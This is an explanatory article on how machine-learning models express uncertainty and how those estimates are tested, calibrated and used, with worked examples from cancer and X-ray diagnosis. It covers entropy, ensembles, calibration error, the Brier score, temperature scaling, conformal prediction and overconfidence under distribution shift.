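# Uncertainty estimates as a measure of a model's confidence, and what they leave unexplained

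## What is an uncertainty estimate, and how does it differ from an explanation?

An uncertainty estimate is a number, a range or a set of outcomes that expresses a machine-learning model's confidence in one of its outputs. A 70% chance of rain is an uncertainty estimate, and so is a temperature forecast of 20 degrees give or take two. Engineers attach such estimates to classifiers, which sort cases into fixed categories such as "tumour" and "no tumour", and to language models, which write text. Doctors, lenders and other users can use these estimates to decide whether to accept an output, check it or hand the case to a colleague.

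An explanation of a decision is an account of which considerations led to the output and what would have changed it. People who want to rely on a model usually want both an uncertainty estimate and an explanation, and the word "transparency" covers both, so the two are easy to confuse.

### Probability, confidence and entropy

For each case, most classifiers compute a predictive distribution: a probability for every possible outcome, all of them adding up to 1. Confidence is the probability that the model's output is correct. The textbook definition, from Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, is c(x) = P(L = 1), where L takes the value 1 if the prediction for input x is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In practice the figure is usually the largest probability in the distribution. Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

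H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K)

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K outcomes are equally likely.

Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, illustrate the point with two hypothetical cancer diagnoses. Each has three possible outcomes, and the model's answer is "no cancer" both times, but the spread differs a good deal. With invented figures and natural logarithms, the pair might look like this:

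| | No cancer | Early-stage cancer | Advanced cancer | Confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Patient B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.08 |

The maximum entropy for three outcomes is 1.10, so patient B's distribution is close to uniform. A system that showed only the top answer would give both patients the same result, even though the model assigns a 60% probability to patient B having cancer at one of the two stages.

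Predictions with the same confidence can also have different entropies. Distributions of 0.50, 0.50, 0 and of 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 have the same top probability, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. Entropy also doesn't depend on which outcome is most likely. If the model had given patient A a 90% probability of advanced cancer and split the rest evenly, the entropy would still be 0.39. Bhatt and colleagues see a use for this, since a hospital that wants to pass doubtful cases to a doctor may care only how doubtful they are.

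Writers differ in how they use "confidence" and "uncertainty". Mucsányi and colleagues treat confidence as one minus uncertainty. Beigi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Uncertainty*, object to this because a network trained only on cats and dogs may classify a bird as one of them with high confidence. For them, confidence is a score the model outputs, while uncertainty concerns how well its training has prepared it for a given input.

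### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the case. For example, a medical test with many false positives leaves doubt about a patient's diagnosis, and a handwritten digit could be a 1 or a 7. Mucsányi and colleagues also include ambiguity in the question. Their example is a photograph of a cluttered desk from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The official label is "desk", but the categories "monitor" and "coffee mug" would be just as defensible. More training data of the same kind does not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but a different kind of data may, such as results from a more reliable test.

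Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, breast cancer is more common in older patients, so a training set may contain few young ones. Many different models will fit that data about equally well but make different predictions for a 25-year-old woman. Bhatt and colleagues also count uncertainty about which type of model to use as epistemic, as when developers have fitted a straight line to a relationship that may be curved.

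Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful in practice because they have different remedies. A team that pays experts to label more cases wherever total uncertainty is high may spend its money on cases that will stay ambiguous.

To put numbers on the two, researchers commonly use an ensemble, a group of models that they train separately for the same task. Averaging the members' predictions gives one distribution, and its entropy divides exactly:

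entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement between them

The average entropy of the members' predictions represents aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty within each model taken alone. The disagreement term, called mutual information, represents epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much we would learn about the outcome by finding out which member is correct.

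Suppose both members of a two-member ensemble give a patient a 50% chance of cancer. The average is 50%, with an entropy of 0.693, the maximum for two outcomes. Each member's own entropy is also 0.693, so the disagreement is zero and all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one member instead gives 99% and the other 1%, the average and its entropy stay the same, but each member's own entropy is only 0.056, and the remaining 0.637 is disagreement. A doctor who saw only the average could not tell these cases apart, though a better test might reduce the uncertainty in the first case and more training data might reduce it in the second.

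With only one ordinary model, there is no disagreement between ensemble members to measure, so the model's entropy captures only the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, as Bhatt and colleagues point out. Researchers have not settled whether even an ensemble can reliably separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

### How models produce the estimates

A classifier produces output probabilities with almost no extra computation. Its last layer turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Any set of scores can be converted this way, so the reason to treat the results as probabilities has to come from the training. Developers usually train a classifier to minimise cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If an event has a true probability a and the model gives it q, the expected loss is −a log q − (1 − a) log(1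 − q). This is smallest exactly when q = a, so a figure that is too high or too low raises the loss on average. On a finite set of examples, however, this argument applies only to the frequencies in those examples. Mucsányi and colleagues stress that it guarantees nothing about unseen cases, and developers still have to check calibration, the agreement between confidence and how often the model is right.

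To build an ensemble, developers train several models in different ways and average their predictions. Bhatt and colleagues ranked ensembles of neural networks among the best methods then available, but also among those needing the most computation, since every member has to be trained and run. Bayesian averaging extends the idea to all possible settings of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It starts from a prior distribution over the weights, updates it on the training data by Bayes' rule, and averages the predictions of all settings in proportion to their updated probability. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a large neural network, so practitioners approximate it, often with a sample of settings.

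Uncertainty estimates need adapting for language models, because the possible outputs do not form a short fixed list. Language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assign a probability to each. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, but it shrinks as answers get longer. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) therefore uses the geometric mean. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71.

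A deeper difficulty is that the figure applies to one string of words, while many strings can express the same meaning. Token probabilities therefore mix variation in wording with uncertainty about the content, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026). One way around this is repeated sampling, in which a user asks the model the same question several times. If seven answers out of ten agree, the confidence is 0.7. Free-text answers also require a test for agreement. Kuhn and colleagues, whose method the survey describes, use a second model to check whether two answers entail each other. The method groups answers that do, such as "Paris" and "It is Paris", and the entropy over the groups measures how much the answers vary in meaning.

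Another uncertainty estimate is stated confidence, which a language model reports in numbers or words when asked. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) separates explicit scores from hedging phrases such as "probably". *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes three prompts for eliciting stated confidence. The first asks for an answer and a score together, which is easy to read but can leave the model fixed on the answer it already favours. The second asks for two candidate answers with a probability for each. The third asks for a full set of probabilities that add up to 1, with "None of the above" as an option for open-ended questions, so a high probability for one candidate leaves less for the others.

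Stated confidence and repeated sampling need only the model's text, so they work for commercial systems that don't reveal token probabilities. Researchers also combine methods. One of the four approaches in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) uses both the probability the model assigns to an answer and the consistency of repeated answers.

### "How sure?" and "why this output?"

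All these procedures produce a figure or a spread. By contrast, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". One common form is the counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the prediction. The report's example is a missed train, which you would have caught if you had reached the platform 15 minutes earlier. For patient A, a counterfactual might be that the model would have answered "early-stage cancer" if the lump had been larger, which nobody could work out from the row 0.90, 0.05, 0.05.

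Mucsányi and colleagues open their book with one example about explainability and one about uncertainty. In the first, ten AI doctors diagnose stomach cancer and recommend chemotherapy, and most people will want someone to point to the cancer in the images. In the second, a self-driving car is on a winding road along a cliff, and the passenger needs it to detect that the surroundings are unusual and ask for a human driver. The book also distinguishes the "what" of a task, the relation between an input X and a label Y, from the "how", the cues Z on which a system bases its prediction. A classifier of cars, for example, may respond to the body of the car or to the highway behind it. The predictive distribution is a distribution of Y given X, and Z does not appear in it or in a confidence or entropy calculated from it.

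Bhatt and colleagues observe that research on algorithmic transparency had mostly focused on explainability. But a person can understand why a model behaved as it did and still be unable to judge whether it is wrong or lacks the knowledge for the task. A doctor may learn that a diagnosis rested on family history and one test result, yet not know how many similar patients were in the training data. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose uncertainty as a complementary form of transparency. It can help developers find groups that are under-represented in the data, help users weigh an output against their own judgement, and help both trust a system to the right degree. They add that the estimates must be well calibrated, since otherwise they give people false information.

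If the two forms are complementary, neither can replace the other. Bhatt and colleagues do loosen the distinction at one point, where they write that a model's uncertainty can help explain an automatic decision. In their example, missing a cancer is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. The policy that minimizes average harm is then to report cancer whenever its probability exceeds 1/101, or just under 1%. A patient with a 3% probability therefore gets the report "cancer". The probability and the relative harms of the two errors fully explain why the patient got that report, but they don't explain why the model estimated the probability at 3%.

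Mucsányi and colleagues go further, calling well-calibrated confidence estimates "great explanation tools" and arguing that they are a good way for a user to learn about the model and its output. Under that heading they list three questions: how uncertain the model was, which factor made it uncertain, and what additional training data would make it more confident. A confidence value answers only the first. Answering the other two requires explaining the uncertainty, which is different from explaining the decision. Their book also gives explainability and uncertainty separate chapters, so the disagreement with Bhatt and colleagues is largely about how broadly to use the word "explanation". The drawback of the broad usage is that it lets an organisation answer a request for reasons with a percentage.

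### How two official schemes draw the line

NIST sets out four principles for AI systems that are meant to be explainable. The "explanation" principle requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. "Meaningful" requires that the intended audience can understand them, and "explanation accuracy" requires that they correctly reflect how the system arrived at the output. Uncertainty falls under the fourth principle, "knowledge limits", which holds that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output.

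Phillips and colleagues illustrate knowledge limits with a program that identifies birds. The program should decline to name a species if a user submits a picture of an apple, which is outside its domain, or a picture of a bird so blurry that confidence in the best answer falls below a threshold. A program could do this without error and still never give a reason for the species it does name. It would then satisfy the principle of knowledge limits but fail the principle of explanation.

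The separation is not complete. A diagram in the NIST report presents knowledge limits as a property of explanations, and Phillips and colleagues describe the response that there is no bird in the picture as both an answer and an explanation, though it explains only the refusal. The definition of explanation is deliberately broad and sets no standard of quality, so an organisation might try to pass off a bare confidence score as "evidence". The requirement of explanation accuracy makes that harder, since a score does not describe how the system reached its output.

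British guidance on explaining AI decisions puts the uncertainty of a result and the reasons for a decision under different types of explanation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees data protection, and The Alan Turing Institute issued the guidance in May 2020 (SCL, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, 2020). It sets out good practice and is not a statutory code (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, *Part 2*). The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. A rationale explanation gives the reasons that led to a decision, in language a lay person can follow. A safety and performance explanation covers accuracy, reliability and "a clear representation of the uncertainty of the results", for which the ICO suggests confidence intervals and error bars.

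Both types are called explanations here, so the British usage is closer to the textbook's than to Bhatt and colleagues'. But the two types support different objections. Someone who has the rationale can argue that the reasoning was flawed, or work out what to change before applying again. With the information on safety and performance, a person can argue that the result may well be wrong in their case, but can't point to the mistake.

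## How is a confidence value tested and used?

Developers test a model's confidence values by collecting many cases with known answers and counting how often the model was right at each level of confidence. A single X-ray is not enough to test a confidence of 0.95, because a right diagnosis and a wrong one are both compatible with that value.

Suppose a model has sorted 1,000 chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and that it gives only three confidence values. The figures are invented:

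| Confidence | X-rays | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 380 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 300 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The model is right on 740 X-rays, an accuracy of 74%, while its average confidence is 80%.

### Calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

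P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true label and P̂ the confidence. In words, of all the outputs with confidence p, a share p is correct. The X-ray model meets this condition at 0.95 and is overconfident at 0.80 and 0.60.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Most models give confidence values on a continuous scale, so developers first sort the cases into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.8 to 0.9. They then take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin and weight it by the bin's share of the cases:

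ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

For the X-rays, this is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.06. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here.

Suppose a second model is also 74% accurate and gives every X-ray a confidence of 0.74. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence values don't help a doctor decide which of the 1,000 diagnoses to trust. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists this as one of seven weaknesses of calibration error.

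Several of the others come from the bins. If the X-ray model had been right on 270 of the 300 cases at 0.80, it would have been underconfident there by 0.10 and overconfident at 0.60 by the same amount. A single bin holding both groups would have an average confidence and an accuracy of 0.70, so the two errors would cancel. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the calibration error of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms depending on whether 10 or 20 bins were used. Most of the model's stated confidence values were numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, so moving a bin's boundary slightly shifted many answers into a different bin.

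Small samples can also make the measured calibration error misleading. If a model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to each of ten X-rays, the share of correct diagnoses can be 0.9 or 1.0 but not 0.95, so the gap in that bin is at least 0.05 even if the model is perfectly calibrated. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) found that with little data a perfectly calibrated model can show a higher calibration error than a mediocre one. The measured error also tends to fall as the test set grows, according to Lane, so figures from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that, without assumptions about the data, no method can consistently estimate the squared form of the error from a finite sample.

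The standard calibration error also uses only the label with the highest probability and pools all the labels together. Suppose the model answers "no pneumonia" for 360 of the 400 X-rays at 0.95 and is right on 352, and answers "pneumonia" for the other 40 and is right on 28. The total is still 380 out of 400, but a diagnosis of pneumonia with a confidence of 0.95 is right only 70% of the time. Class-wise calibration, which tests the probabilities for each label separately, would reveal this.

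### The Brier score

The Brier score, which meteorologists first used for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the result:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence in output i, and yᵢ is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. (A more general version averages over the probabilities of all labels.) Lower scores are better. At a confidence of 0.95, each correct diagnosis adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum and each wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The group at 0.95 contributes 19 in total, the group at 0.80 contributes 66 and the group at 0.60 contributes 78. Dividing the sum of 163 by 1,000 gives a Brier score of 0.163.

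Like cross-entropy loss, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so reporting the true probability gives the best score on average. If the model had given the second group 0.70 instead of 0.80, that group's contribution would have dropped from 66 to 63.

Lane describes a way to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower values are better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy. Uncertainty is the score of a model that always gives the overall accuracy as its confidence, in this case 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192. The X-ray model's Brier score is 0.006 − 0.035 + 0.192 = 0.163. The model with a constant confidence of 0.74 has a reliability and a resolution of zero, so its score is 0.192. The Brier score therefore correctly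 ranks the X-ray model ahead of the constant one, an order that the calibration error reverses.

The Brier score's weakness is that it combines accuracy and the quality of the confidence values in one number. A model that is right on 90% of the X-rays and gives all of them a confidence of 0.90 has a Brier score of 0.09, much better than 0.163. Yet its confidence values don't help identify the 100 errors. The three-part split would reveal this problem, but Lane warns that it is informative only when several cases share the same confidence value, which is rare for a model with a continuous scale.

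### Ranking ability

To find the errors, a user needs correct outputs to have higher confidence than incorrect ones. The common measure of this is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_correct > c_incorrect) + ½ P(c_correct = c_incorrect)

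The 740 correct and 260 incorrect diagnoses form 192,400 pairs. The correct diagnosis has the higher confidence in 122,700 of them, and the two are equal in 49,000. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (122,700 + 24,500) / 192,400, or about 0.77. A perfect ranking would score 1. The model with a constant confidence ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as random numbers.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. Halving them all, to 0.475, 0.40 and 0.30, would leave it at 0.77 but ruin the calibration. AUROC also doesn't measure how often the model is right overall. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that a model with a higher AUROC may still be less accurate on the outputs its users accept.

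### Accepting some outputs and reviewing the rest

Selective prediction puts the ranking to use. A hospital sets a threshold, accepts the model's diagnosis when the confidence reaches it, and sends the remaining X-rays to a radiologist. The answer rate is the share of cases in which it accepts the diagnosis. (Rabanser and Papernot call this share "coverage", a word with another meaning in conformal prediction, discussed below.) The X-ray model offers three choices:

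| Lowest confidence accepted | Answer rate | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 20 of 400 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 70% | 110 of 700 | 15.7% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 260 of 1,000 | 26% |

With the constant model, the hospital could only accept all of the diagnoses or none. If it picked 400 X-rays at random, it would expect 104 wrong diagnoses among them instead of 20.

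Rabanser and Papernot compare such results with a perfect ordering, in which every correct output comes before every incorrect one. For a model with accuracy a, the best possible accuracy at answer rate r is 1 as long as r is no larger than a, and a/r beyond that. With 740 correct diagnoses, a perfect ordering would give no errors at answer rates of 40% and 70%. The X-ray model falls short by 5 and 15.7 percentage points at those rates. A better ranking may not close the whole gap, since some of the uncertainty may be aleatoric. Rabanser and Papernot also attribute part of the gap to models that are too simple for the task, to chance in small test sets, and to imperfect training or a change in the cases. Even with 400 answers, 20 errors are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

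The table does not settle which threshold is best, because that depends on costs. Let E be the cost of acting on a wrong diagnosis and R the cost of a review, and assume for now that the radiologist is always right. If the model's diagnosis is correct with probability p, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)E, and a review costs R. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p)E < R, or

p > 1 − R/E

The total costs for the 1,000 X-rays, with the cost of one review as the unit, are as follows:

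| Cost of an error | Threshold | Review all | Accept 0.95 only | Accept 0.80 and above | Accept all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1,000 | 660 | **630** | 780 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1,000 | **680** | 740 | 1,040 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1,000 | **800** | 1,400 | 2,600 |
| 30 | 0.97 | **1,000** | 1,200 | 3,600 | 7,800 |

When an error costs as much as 30 reviews, the model saves the hospital nothing, because even the group of predictions it is most confident in contains too many errors.

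The row with an error cost of 4 shows why calibration matters for a threshold. The formula gives a threshold of 0.75, so a hospital that trusted the confidence values would accept the group at 0.80. But only 70% of those diagnoses are correct, so the total cost is 740, compared with 680 if the hospital had reviewed that group. Bhatt and colleagues describe the same danger in a system that calls a doctor whenever it estimates more than a 5% chance of error, a rule that makes sense if an error costs as much as 20 reviews. Overconfidence in such a system leads to unnecessary or missed treatment, while underconfidence takes up the doctor's time with cases that the model had right.

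If radiologists are also wrong in a share h of the cases they review, the threshold falls to 1 − h − R/E. With E = 10 and h = 0.05, it is 0.85 instead of 0.90. This assumes that h is the same for all cases, but the X-rays that reach the radiologist may be the hardest ones. The same problem affects thresholds in clinical use.

### Recalibration

A developer who finds that confidence values are too high can correct them without retraining the model. The correction requires held-out cases, which are labelled cases that the model was not trained on. A large network may classify almost all of its training cases correctly, so a confidence close to 1 would look justified on them.

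Guo and colleagues made one such correction, temperature scaling, widely known. They compared LeNet, a small image classifier from 1998, with ResNet, a much larger network with 110 layers, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced its calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. Those networks are now old, and Lane cites later research in which more recent image models were among the best calibrated. But Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, call temperature scaling the most popular method for calibrating classifiers, and it is now part of scikit-learn, a standard software library.

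Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores z that the network computes for the labels by one positive number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities out, and one below 1 concentrates them. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on the held-out cases. Equivalently, they can raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, the distribution 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 for patient A in the previous section becomes 0.68, 0.16, 0.16.

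The model's answer for patient A is still "no cancer". Dividing a list of numbers by the same positive number never changes which one is largest, so the top label for every case, and therefore the accuracy, stays the same at every temperature. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the scores with this property. More flexible linear methods can change the answers, and they have many more numbers to fit. One of these, matrix scaling, raised the calibration error of the 110-layer ResNet to 25.49% in experiments by Guo and colleagues.

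A single temperature cannot repair every kind of miscalibration. The X-ray model needs no correction at 0.95, a temperature of about 1.6 to bring 0.80 down to 0.70, and an infinite one to bring 0.60 down to 0.50. The best compromise, if the held-out cases show the same frequencies, is about 1.2. An alternative is to replace each confidence value with the share of correct held-out cases in its group, a method called histogram binning:

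| | Confidence values | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.163 | 0.77 | 74% |
| Temperature of 1.2 | 0.92, 0.76, 0.58 | 0.055 | 0.161 | 0.77 | 74% |
| Histogram binning | 0.95, 0.70, 0.50 | 0 | 0.157 | 0.77 | 74% |
| Constant confidence | 0.74 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 | 74% |

Neither correction changes the diagnoses or the order of the groups here, so the hospital still gets 5% errors at an answer rate of 40%. Recalibration can only help it decide which groups to accept. With an error cost of 4 and a threshold of 0.75, the hospital correctly sends the middle group to the radiologist if it uses histogram binning, but still accepts that group if it uses the temperature-scaled value of 0.76. This example hides a drawback of histogram binning on a continuous scale, where it erases the order of cases within a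 bin by giving them all the same value.

When there are more than two labels, temperature scaling can change the order of cases by confidence, but never a case's top label. Take one case with probabilities of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24 and another with 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. With T = 2, the top probabilities become 0.42 and 0.47, so the second case now ranks above the first. Rabanser and Papernot expect this effect to matter little. When they tested three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left the distance to the perfect ordering largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced that distance the most, because averaging several predictions can reorder the cases substantially.

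If the set of held-out cases is small, the model may classify all of them correctly. The fitted temperature then goes to zero and every confidence value goes to 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest ruling out temperatures below 1, so that the procedure can never make the model more confident than it was.

### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction takes a different approach to unreliable probabilities. Instead of correcting them, it uses them to build a prediction set, a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called its coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage for the three diagnoses "no cancer", "early-stage cancer" and "advanced cancer", and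 has 99 held-out patients whose true diagnosis it knows. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the 99 patients and give each a score of 1 minus the probability of the true diagnosis. A patient with early-stage cancer to whom the model gave 0.35 for that diagnosis gets a score of 0.65. High scores mean that the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. The general rule for n held-out cases and an error rate α is to multiply n + 1 by 1 − α and round up, which here gives 100 × 0.9 = 90.
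4. For a new patient, compute 1 minus the probability for each possible diagnosis, and include every diagnosis whose result does not exceed the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.70, a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 0.30 to enter the set. Patient A, with 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, gets the set {no cancer}. Patient B, with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, gets {no cancer, early-stage cancer}. The doctor can see from the larger set that the model did not rule out cancer.

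To prove the guarantee, we add the new patient's score, computed with the still unknown true diagnosis, to the other 99. If the new patient comes from the same source as the others, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true diagnosis exactly when the rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90% if there are no ties. Using the 89th score would have given only 89%. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

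It does require exchangeability, the assumption that any ordering of the 100 patients is equally probable. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can violate it, and then the 90% is no longer guaranteed.

Poor probabilities don't invalidate the guarantee, but they make the sets less useful. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The sets are then random collections of labels, just large enough to contain the true label at the guaranteed rate. Like the constant confidence of 0.74, they meet their target but don't help anyone tell easy cases from hard ones.

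The 90% is also an average over possible groups of held-out patients and over new patients. For a particular group of 99 held-out patients, the long-run coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and for a group of 999, by about 1. Angelopoulos and Bates add that this simple score tends to give hard subgroups less than 90% coverage and easy ones more, so 90% coverage is not guaranteed for an individual patient.

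For the same reason, a hospital should be careful about combining prediction sets with selective prediction. It might accept the model's answer whenever the set contains a single diagnosis. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients get a set with all three possible diagnoses and 600 get a set with one. The sets of three always contain the correct diagnosis, so all 100 misses that 90% coverage allows could be among the 600. In that case, the hospital would accept wrong diagnoses for 17% of those 600 patients, even though the coverage guarantee holds.

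## Why can a model be confident and wrong?

Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong in 5% of the cases to which it gives a confidence of 0.95. A model is overconfident when it makes confident errors more often than its confidence values imply. Overconfidence can have several causes, most of which cannot be detected from the confidence values alone.

### Inputs far from the training data

Suppose a model computes the probability of a tumour from a single measurement x with the logistic function of 2x:

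p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

The measurements in the model's training data all lay between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the model gives a probability of 0.88. At x = 10 it gives 0.999999998, although that value is far outside the training range and may be a faulty reading. The formula depends on how far x is from 0, where the two labels are equally likely, not on how far x is from the nearest training case.

Recalibration does not solve this. A temperature of 2 lowers the probability at x = 1 to 0.73, but at x = 10 it is still 0.99995. An ensemble may not help either. If its members have slopes between 1.5 and 2.5 instead of 2, they all give a probability above 0.999999 at x = 10. Their disagreement, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, is then close to zero even though there are no data there.

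In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this happens in a large family of neural networks, those that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for every label is a straight-line function of the input. If an input keeps moving away from the origin in a fixed direction, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each score then changes at a constant rate, so the label with the highest rate keeps increasing its lead and its probability approaches 1. Dividing the scores by a temperature slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

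The theorem assumes that no two labels have identical rates in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement for a normally trained network. It holds for almost every direction, but it requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. It also does not cover transformers, the networks behind most language models, because their scores are not straight-line functions within regions.

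Experiments show that image classifiers have a similar problem within the normal range of pixel values. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. It was right on 91% of the test images, with an average confidence of 0.95. On photographs of house numbers, for which none of its labels was correct, its average confidence was still 0.80, and on random noise it was 0.83. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

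They then trained the network to give equal probabilities to all labels on noise images, including some they had altered to raise its confidence. Its average confidence on images of house numbers fell to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. Its average confidence was still 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training images but show other things.

To detect such cases, developers need to check the input itself. For the tumour model, it would be enough to reject every measurement outside the range from −1 to 1. Images have no such simple range, and Hein and colleagues point to research in which models of what normal images look like also rated images of a different kind highly.

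### A change in the cases

A model can give a misleading confidence value even when an input looks familiar. Suppose a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray appears in 60% of patients with pneumonia and in 10% of the others. In a hospital where half the patients have pneumonia, 30 out of every 100 patients have both the patch and the disease, and 5 have the patch alone. A model that answers "pneumonia" with a confidence of 0.86 whenever it detects the patch is therefore calibrated in this hospital. In a screening clinic where only 10% of patients have pneumonia, 6 out of every 100 have both the patch and the disease, and 9 have the patch alone. The X-rays with a patch look the same as in the hospital, so the model still gives a confidence of 0.86, but its answer is right only 40% of the time.

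This is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model meets in use and those it was trained or tested on. Calibration depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model, so a test on last year's patients or another hospital's patients may no longer apply. (A model that relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only in the available data, can fail in the same way.)

The best-known benchmark dates from 2019. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested classifiers on images with 16 types of distortion, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements after replacing some of the categories in its data at random. The table gives the calibration error across the distorted versions of each dataset:

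| Dataset | Level of error | Single network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Ad clicks | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

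The team fitted temperature scaling on undistorted data. It worked well on mildly distorted images but fell behind the ensembles as the distortion grew. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse, and the ensembles were no better calibrated than a single network, although their Brier score was lower. In another test, on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar bacterial DNA, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the sequences to which it gave at least 0.9 confidence.

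Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes that occur in a hospital. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 models and tested them on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new mammography scanners and different staining methods for tissue samples. Calibration consistently improved when they used an ensemble or started from a foundation model, a network that its developers have already trained on a very large and varied collection of data. Combining the two gave the best calibration overall, and recalibrating the ensemble's members before averaging their predictions worked better than recalibrating the average.

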